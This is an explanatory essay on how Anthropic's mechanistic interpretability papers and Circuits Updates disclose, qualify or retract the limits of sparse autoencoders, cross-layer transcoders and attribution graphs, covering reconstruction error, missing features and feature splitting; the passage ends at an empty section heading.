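# How Anthropic's interpretability publications report their own failures, and what followed

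## The methods and the two places where their failures are reported

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out, in steps a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its output. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, has published this kind of work since 2021 on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Their motive was safety. Users and developers kept finding unexpected behaviours in large models years after training, some of them harmful, and a readable account of the computation might explain those behaviours or reveal others in advance. The comparison is a little generous, since nobody ever wrote source code for the computation inside a language model.

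A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. The hidden units of the MLP are called neurons. The model's activations are the values its units take on a particular input.

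### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, which makes them a poorer starting point than they seem. They respond to several things with no evident connection, so knowing that one is active tells a researcher very little. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the paper's own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

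The team's main explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are present on any one token. A space of a few hundred dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and when few concepts are present, the small overlaps between their directions rarely cause much interference. The team calls one such direction or unit a feature if it is active on few inputs, and it often matches a concept that people can name.

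Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, but individual neurons still responded to a mix of inputs, even in models where only one neuron could be active at a time. They explained this with a toy case in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's next token correctly but has to split its probability among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favors the mixed neuron because its loss is lower. The team therefore looked for ways to decompose the activations of models after training.

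Researchers challenged the case against neurons in late 2026, including one who had helped make it. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Anthropic's Chris Olah in 2019 to find the circuit that first served as an example of superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had both misread it. He estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's piece. At Anthropic's own Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed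 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, which is a lot to read even if every neuron is legible. The question is still open, but if Cammarata is right, the field has tolerated the failures of its feature-extraction methods unnecessarily.

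### From autoencoders to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features. Researchers also call this dictionary learning, and the resulting set of features a dictionary. For an activation vector x, the SAE looks for

x ≈ x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant offset. An encoder computes each fᵢ(x) and sets negative values to zero, so that a feature can be fully off. Training then minimises, on average over many samples,

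loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, increases with feature activity, and λ sets its weight. Raising λ lowers L0, the average number of features active on a token, but leaves more of x unexplained. Neither term measures whether a person can understand a feature. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would indicate whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found none that satisfied them. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, and closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 features.

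An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model got from there to the next point, because the MLP layer in between is nonlinear. A transcoder addresses this by taking the MLP layer's input and predicting its output, also through sparse features. Members of the team described early trials in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They could not yet tell whether the features were better or worse than an SAE's, but they saw a large gain for tracing circuits, because the nonlinearity is inside the transcoder and its weights connect directly to those of earlier and later layers.

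Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. A feature of a per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes to its own layer only. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over features from every layer up to that point:

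ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

Here a(ℓ′) holds the feature activations at layer ℓ′, and W(ℓ′→ℓ) holds the weights with which those features write to layer ℓ. The loss again joins a reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

The first sum runs over layers, and the double sum over layers and features. The true MLP output is y(ℓ), ‖Wᵢ(ℓ)‖ is the combined size of all the output weights of feature i at layer ℓ, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts the features that are on. Writing across layers shortens circuits, because one feature can do what would otherwise take a string of near-duplicates, one per layer. The team trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30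 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

Replacing the MLP layers with the CLT gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy, since even the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. It adds back whatever the CLT got wrong on that prompt, and it holds fixed the attention patterns (which position draws on which) and the factors that normalise the residual stream. Its output equals the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps, which the team calls mechanistic faithfulness.

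An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model processes one prompt. It has nodes for the active features, the prompt tokens and the candidate output tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent what the CLT failed to reconstruct. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and they have no interpretation. The arrow from feature s to feature t has a weight of aₛ · w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold is applied.

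Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented acronym. Given the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote its word's first letter, and the paths meet in features that promote "DAG". "National" contributes little in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

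The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then merge related features by hand into supernodes. They test the result by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The diagram readers see is a hand-made simplification of a pruned graph of a corrected copy of the model, and each of these steps can introduce errors.

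### The publications, 2021 to 2026

*A Mathematical Framework* (December 2021) covered attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Olah recalled in the July 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the team could not extract features at the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* followed in September 2022 and *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended SAEs from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On 27 March 2025, the team published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied attribution graphs to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

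The dates come from RSS Parrot's automatic copy of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed. Its 2026 entries include *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April) and a paper on natural language autoencoders (May), for which the team trained Claude to put its internal state into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, about the representations that Claude can report on and reason with, followed in July.

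*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) studies a one-layer transformer, returning to the older programme of reading a network part by part. That programme no longer dominates the team's work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had historically been to decompose models into interpretable components. He said that over the past year the team had moved substantially toward research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

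### Papers and Circuits Updates

The long papers report failures in their limitations sections. The one in *Circuit Tracing* has seven subsections, from missing attention circuits to mechanistic faithfulness, and includes prompts on which the method explains almost nothing.

The thread is Anthropic's own site, so no journal or conference decides what appears on it. Ameisen and colleagues do, however, thank 35 people for comments on an early draft, including Anthropic staff and outsiders such as Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. These readers were well able to find faults, but the authors could decide what to do with their advice. The thread also publishes comments on its papers, some from readers of drafts and some from people who write in long after publication. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) worked on a similar method independently of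 the team and took the more usual route of publishing at a conference, presenting *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* at ICLR. Cunningham has since joined Anthropic.

Circuits Updates are informal collections of short notes. In the standard preface, the team explains that some notes are early work toward later papers and others are minor points it will probably never write up, and asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague who speaks "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". This format lets the team report negative results that would not justify a paper. In the January 2024 issue, for instance, five members of the team described trying to find features in tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, a problem they had expected to be easier than language models. They got interpretable features, mostly templates for different ways of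 drawing a digit, but no clear sign that these were more than clusters of similar images. Achieving a low reconstruction error required either about as many features as images or many features active at once. The team gave up on the problem and turned to language models.

RSS Parrot lists 19 issues of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* from May 2023 to June 2026: two in 2023, eight in 2024, seven in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. At least one more followed in October 2026 (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026). The September 2025 preface still used the phrase "monthly updates" (*Circuits Updates* 2025), though only seven issues came out that year. None came out between July 2023 and January 2024, or between late November 2025 and the beginning of June 2026. The issues have also shrunk, which leaves less room for incidental negative results. The January 2024 issue had seven research notes besides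 plans and open problems, while the June and October 2026 issues had one note each, both from the Fellows Program.

Researchers sign the notes individually. The January 2024 notes name no editor. By September 2024, *Circuits Updates* (2024) credited Jack Lindsey as editor of a note by Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson, and Nick Turner edited the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* note by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026). Ayonrinde and Lindsey name no editor. The editors are teammates, so they provide some check on a note but not an outside one.

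### Disclosure, qualification and retraction

Disclosing a limit means stating it alongside the claim. For example, Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs take attention patterns as given and cannot explain them. This withdraws nothing, because the claim already had that limit when it was published, and anyone who adopts the method can know about it from the start.

Qualifying a claim means returning to it later to narrow it, redefine it or attach conditions. For example, the team noticed that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that never fire together across millions of tokens, and suggested that these connections were interference, a by-product of superposition with no useful role. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the team suggested this "without further evidence". The suggestion may still be right, but readers now know to treat it as a guess.

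Retracting a claim means that nobody should keep relying on it, which is not true of dropping a line of research. When Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to train models without superposition, they did not withdraw their earlier results.

These cases differ in timing as much as in wording. A disclosed limit is published with the method, but a qualification or retraction may come after other people have built on the claim, and then it matters whether they see it. It can also be hard to tell a qualification from a retraction. The January 2024 issue recommended ghost grads, a technique for reviving SAE features that have stopped firing during training. The team later added a line above the note saying that its views on ghost grads had changed and pointing to the March 2024 issue, but left the original text in place. Someone who stops at that line learns that the advice is out of date, but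 not whether the team narrowed it or dropped it.

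## Reconstruction error and the features never found

An SAE never rebuilds a model's activations exactly, and a transcoder never predicts an MLP layer's output exactly. This reconstruction error is the easiest of the methods' failures to measure, because training already computes it. It is much harder to count the concepts that a model represents but the dictionary has no feature for. Researchers have called both problems "dark matter", although a dictionary could do well on one and badly on the other.

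### Why more sparsity means more error

Any 512 independent directions are enough to rebuild a vector of 512 numbers exactly, but a description with hundreds of active features on every token is hard to interpret. An SAE therefore has to use fewer directions for each token, and any part of the vector that those directions can't rebuild becomes error.

The sparsity penalty adds to the error even when the right feature is available. Suppose that an activation vector consists of a single feature's direction, with length r, and that the SAE rebuilds it with an activation of f. The loss is then

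(r − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = r − λ/2. The best reconstruction falls short by λ/2, and if r is smaller than λ/2, the SAE does best to leave the feature off. Researchers call this shortfall shrinkage. A higher λ makes it worse and turns off more of the weak features, so the error grows as L0 falls.

In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues said they still had to improve on shrinkage. They also published results for SAEs with 131,072 features each on small models, at three penalty strengths.

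| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalized error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 3.1% | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 6.6% | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 13.1% | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 6.8% | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 12.5% | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 18.5% | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
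| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 25.5% | 83.9% |

The last column shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. At 100% it predicts as well as with the original activations, and at 0% as badly as with those activations removed. The figures look reassuring partly because removing the activations damages the model badly, which makes 0% a low baseline.

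Raising λ from 2 to 10 cuts the number of active features in the four-layer model's residual stream from about 82 to 9. A person can read nine features, but those nine leave out a quarter of the activation. This tradeoff seems to get worse with depth. At λ = 5, the SAE on the four-layer model's MLP has nearly twice as many active features as the one-layer model's SAE, and still leaves nearly twice the error.

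Conerly and colleagues warned that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many features changed the error by less than 1% but L0 by 30%, so small differences in L0 between two dictionaries mean little. They also acknowledged working only on lowering the loss, which is not what the team ultimately cares about.

### What *Scaling Monosemanticity* left unexplained

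A month later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the team reported training SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore missing, more than in any of the small-model runs. The 65% figure is a single minimum for all three SAEs, so it does not show how much the extra 33 million features reduced the error.

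Templeton and colleagues counted many of those extra features as dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. This was a setback, because the April *Circuits Updates* had reported that under 1% of features were dead and said that the team could train dictionaries of several million features without issues. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training might reduce the number. The test may also overstate the problem, since a sample of 10 million tokens cannot distinguish a dead feature from one that fires once in 100 million.

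The paper also reports that the researchers could not find features for some concepts the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. To look for a feature for each borough, the researchers gave the model a prompt that mentioned the borough and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether the explanation was specific to the borough. Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

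Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it comes up. Templeton and colleagues tested this with 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They measured how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data and checked whether each dictionary had a feature for it. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. With 12 million working features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have an even chance of getting a feature in a dictionary with about a billion working features.

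The SAEs learned from a mix of text very similar to the model's own training data, so the researchers could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a feature because the model had seen it too seldom or because the SAE had. They also cautioned that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. The 60% figure for London therefore counts only the boroughs with a dedicated feature, and the dictionary may capture more of them through combinations of features.

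### Dark matter as features nobody has extracted

Olah made a general argument from these gaps in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a note in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He wrote that the largest SAE had resolved 13 million features, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude also knows about small coffee shops in the city and which streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each of these has a feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, and the missing ones are correspondingly rare.

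The same reasoning applies to people. Claude knew who Olah was, but the team was a long way from extracting a "Chris Olah" feature. Olah also raised the possibility of memorization features, each tied to a particular piece of text the model has memorized, which could be very numerous and very rare. Rare features might then be the vast majority of all features, though less important because they seldom matter. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that had so far picked out the brightest stars, and wrote that without a breakthrough it might be "effectively impossible" to resolve features rarer than some level.

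A rough calculation with the figures from *Scaling Monosemanticity* supports Olah's pessimism. The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features times the amount of training data. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. A hundred times as many features would then need a hundred times as much data and ten thousand times as much computation. Olah left open whether some variant of dictionary learning could be orders of magnitude more efficient.

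The weaker step in the argument is the assumption that a coffee shop Claude can talk about has its own direction. The model might instead represent the shop through a combination of more general features, as in the New York example. Olah presented the idea as a possibility, with a question mark in the title. Nobody can count features that no dictionary contains, so there are only estimates of this kind of dark matter.

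In the same issue, Olah published "The Next Five Hurdles", a personal list of the remaining obstacles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. Missing features are one of the five. A year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem, but he thought SAEs had since made very significant progress on it. He was fairly optimistic about the new list. Superposition had made it hard to study the problems that came after it, but he thought researchers could work on the five hurdles in parallel and learn a good deal about networks without overcoming all of them. This seems right for missing features, since a dictionary that lacks features for most coffee shops may still have every feature that matters on a given prompt.

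Other researchers adopted the term in Olah's sense. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), for example, is about specialised SAEs for rare concepts.

### Dark matter as unexplained activation

Rare features can be very numerous and still account for little of the reconstruction error. A billion features that each fire once in a billion tokens would add an average of one active feature per token, compared with the few hundred that a large SAE already uses. Unless these rare features are unusually strong, they are unlikely to explain the missing third of the variance on their own.

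Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used the term for that missing variance. They started from a result by Leo Gao and colleagues, who had measured how reconstruction error falls as SAEs get larger. The curve that fitted best levelled off above zero, which suggests that part of the error would remain however many features an SAE had. Engels and colleagues examined the error itself, for publicly available SAEs on the open models Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. For an activation vector x with the reconstruction x̂, they split it into two parts:

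x − x̂ = Bx + n

Here B is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation vector x, and n is the part of the error that Bx fails to predict. If the dictionary only lacks some directions, what it leaves out is close to a linear function of x, so Bx can capture it. A large n suggests that the error also has another cause.

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. According to the paper's summary, the linear prediction captures about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Across individual SAEs, it captured 15% to 72% of the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variation in size. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Shrinkage alone could not explain the predictability, because a prediction that only made up for shrinkage would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near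 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

The nonlinear part of the error is more worrying than the linear part. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, for a fixed L0, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, so almost all the improvement from a larger dictionary came from reducing the linear part. In other layers it fell slightly. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma SAE. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability tests. These differences are modest, but like the scaling result, they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would eventually find.

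Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. The first kept the dictionary but used a slower, more careful procedure to choose which features to activate. This cut the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The second used the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model to predict the error, and recovered 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part. The team's main remedy in 2024 was to train larger dictionaries, which will not remove the nonlinear error if it really is constant at a given sparsity.

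### What the error does to the model, and how scores can hide it

The error matters because the model uses information in it. Engels and colleagues tested this by running Gemma 2 9B on the SAE's reconstruction and then adding back the two parts of the error one at a time. Each part, including the one that is hard for SAEs to learn, improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

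A related dispute was about whether SAE errors do more damage than their size would suggest. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, and called the errors pathological. Random directions mostly point where activations rarely vary, so follow-up work by Stefan Heimersheim with Jake Mendel and with Daniel Lee used the difference between two real activations for a fairer comparison. As Engels and colleagues recount, these studies found that SAE errors do harm, but no more than other realistic changes of the same size. Gurnee later became one of the core contributors to *Circuit Tracing*.

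More recent work casts doubt on the measurement itself. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten open models in which a few activations are far larger than all the others. In the middle layers, these massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, and this can hide poor performance everywhere else. If w is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, then

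unexplained overall = w · (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) · (unexplained elsewhere)

The first term is close to zero, so the overall figure understates the error elsewhere by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). On Qwen-2.5-7B, where w is about 99.9%, the SAEs failed to explain 0.04% of the variance overall but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, a rate about 890 times as high.

The dominant direction also distorts which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained the same kind of SAE several times from different random starting points and ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Each SAE represented the dominant direction with a different set of features. When the researchers removed the direction before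 training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. The SAEs still left a substantial part of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

This finding applies to Anthropic's SAEs only in part. With a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, at least 95% of the top 50 features recurred in every model that Delisle and Tan compared. But explained variance is calculated the same way for every type of SAE. If much of Claude 3 Sonnet's variance lies along one direction, the SAEs explained less than 65% of the rest, and 65% is not a fair summary.

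### How closely cross-layer transcoders match the model

CLTs also leave some reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88 for the 10-million-feature CLT on their 18-layer research model, and of 21.7% at an L0 of 235 for the 30-million-feature CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Haiku CLT had three times as many features, and nearly three times as many active on each token, yet its error was almost twice as large. Haiku was evidently much harder to approximate, and it mattered more because the team's main case studies are about it.

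These errors are layer averages, measured with the CLT reading the original model's activations. In the full replacement model, each layer receives inputs that earlier errors have altered, so the errors can compound.

The replacement model matched the 18-layer model's most likely next token 50% of the time, on prompts that Ameisen and colleagues had filtered. They sampled the prompts at random from an open dataset, but kept only those on which the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removed what they called "boring" tokens, such as the end of a word that can only finish one way. Leaving out these easy tokens probably lowers the score, but leaving out tokens that the model gets wrong may raise it, because its predictions there may be harder to reproduce. The match rate on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower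 than 50%. In the paper's introduction, Ameisen and colleagues write that the replacement model matches the original model's outputs in about half of cases, without mentioning the filter.

### Error nodes and the two graph scores

An attribution graph avoids the compounding because its error nodes correct each layer's output, which makes the final output exact however poor the dictionary is. The April 2024 *Circuits Updates* had already made this point about *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues that used similar error terms. The update noted that an SAE with no features at all would give a sparse circuit made up entirely of error nodes, which nobody could interpret. An exact output therefore doesn't show how much a graph explains.

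An error node represents the missing part of an MLP's output. That part had causes in the original model, namely the tokens and the earlier layers, but the graph records only its value on that prompt, so a researcher tracing a path backwards has to stop at the error node. In the graph for one obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes over the disguised words were error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on errors with two scores. They first take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these rescaled weights, the influence of one node on another over paths of any length is the matching entry of

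B = A + A² + A³ + …

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. Completeness is the share of a node's direct input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

A small graph makes the difference clear. Suppose that the output gets 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node, and that the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. Only one path runs from the token to the output, so

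replacement = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and a non-error share of 0.8. The feature has a weight of 0.8, which is its influence on the output, and a non-error share of 0.5:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67

The completeness score counts the last step as explained even though half of what led to it is unknown, while the replacement score counts a chain only if all of it is explained.

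The paper reports both scores for a prompt about patent examiners, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". It compares a 10-million-feature CLT with PLTs that have the same total number of features.

| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT and the PLTs have almost equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores, probably because the PLTs' paths are longer. On another prompt, about capital cities, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the PLTs'. If every step keeps the share that the completeness score suggests, the CLT should keep 0.80 to the power of 2.3, or about 0.60, and the PLTs 0.78 to the power of 3.7, or about 0.40. Both are close to the reported replacement scores. This check is rough because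 the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the PLTs lose more mainly because their paths have more steps. It also means that the CLT's graph can be misleading despite a high replacement score, if the original model works through a longer chain of steps that the CLT skips.

The team also averaged both scores over 260 prompts and found the same pattern. Switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores most, and adding features also helped substantially, with diminishing returns. Even on the patent prompt, 39% of the influence on the output comes from reconstruction errors at intermediate steps.

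The graphs that people read explain less than this, because pruning discards nodes and the team then counts the discarded nodes as errors. For another invented acronym, "International Advanced Security Group", a lightly pruned graph of 236 nodes has a completeness of 0.87. The default setting leaves 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter one leaves 27 nodes and 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the computation the final hand-made diagrams cover, because these often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem.

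Other groups have adopted the scores but sometimes define them differently. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, has its own versions of both, which count only the features that a user has put into groups, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). The same graph can therefore score high by Anthropic's definition and low on Neuronpedia. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) treats errors as a possible source of information and includes the influence of error nodes among the graph statistics it uses to check a model's reasoning.

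A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a better graph, either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applied both scores to 300 conversations, using features that describe a whole turn in the dialogue. Its nested dictionary had a slightly higher error on single tokens than an ordinary SAE (0.167 against 0.162), but it did better on the graph scores than ordinary token features that the researchers combined over each turn afterwards.

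The limitations section of *Circuit Tracing* combines both senses of "dark matter". Ameisen and colleagues use the term for the model's unobserved mechanisms, which they say stay hidden partly because the dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model may know. They also describe a source of error that neither score measures, the gap between what a feature responds to and the label a person gives it. They write that their labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active. A graph with no error nodes could therefore still mislead its readers.

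## Features that split, overlap or miss cases of their concept

Researchers usually label a feature after reading a sample of the text that activates it. This works well if the feature fires whenever its concept is present, but often several features each cover some of the concept's cases. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. The number of features that share a concept depends on the size of the dictionary.

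### Splitting, from 2023 to 2025

Their main example was base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token in these strings. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third picked out base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers saw no obvious rule in it until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces in a row. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

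Bricken and colleagues discussed feature splitting under the heading "Features which seemed like Bugs", and treated it as a property of dictionary learning rather than a bug. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary merges the members of a cluster. If so, a small dictionary would summarize a large one, and choosing the right size would matter less than it seems. They were also pleased that the method had found a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

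In the same paper, the researchers traced mathematics and physics features across the three dictionaries and saw features merge as well as split. This does not fit a simple picture in which one dictionary summarizes and another adds detail. Their Arabic-script feature also failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the") in a random sample, and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places.

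By March 2025 the team was treating splitting as a limitation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a CLT feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature they found fired on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

Twelve prompts for one word make a small test, and the results don't show whether the CLT broke up a general "say 'during'" step or the model never had one. Either way, a larger dictionary, the obvious remedy for missing concepts, also makes the features narrower. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a smaller CLT might help with splitting but would capture less of the model's computation.

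### Supernodes as a manual repair

The team works around splitting by merging related features into supernodes. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" graph, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so drawing them as one box loses little.

Other groupings need more judgement. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one supernode combines features for the name Michael, a feature for the full name and features for other celebrities. It also includes polysemantic features, one of which responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

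Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features by hand is laborious and probably loses information. The simplified diagram no longer shows which features in a group contributed to the effect, or what else those features respond to. It is also hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over to another prompt, where different but related features may be active.

The loss of objectivity seems more serious. The researchers group features by shared contexts, effects or connections, depending on which matters for their claim about the mechanism, so the claim helps shape the evidence for it. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent the groups are and left readers to judge. Experiments on the original model offer some protection, since suppressing a badly chosen group should not have the predicted effect, but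 a successful experiment does not show that every feature in the group belongs there.

### Specificity and sensitivity

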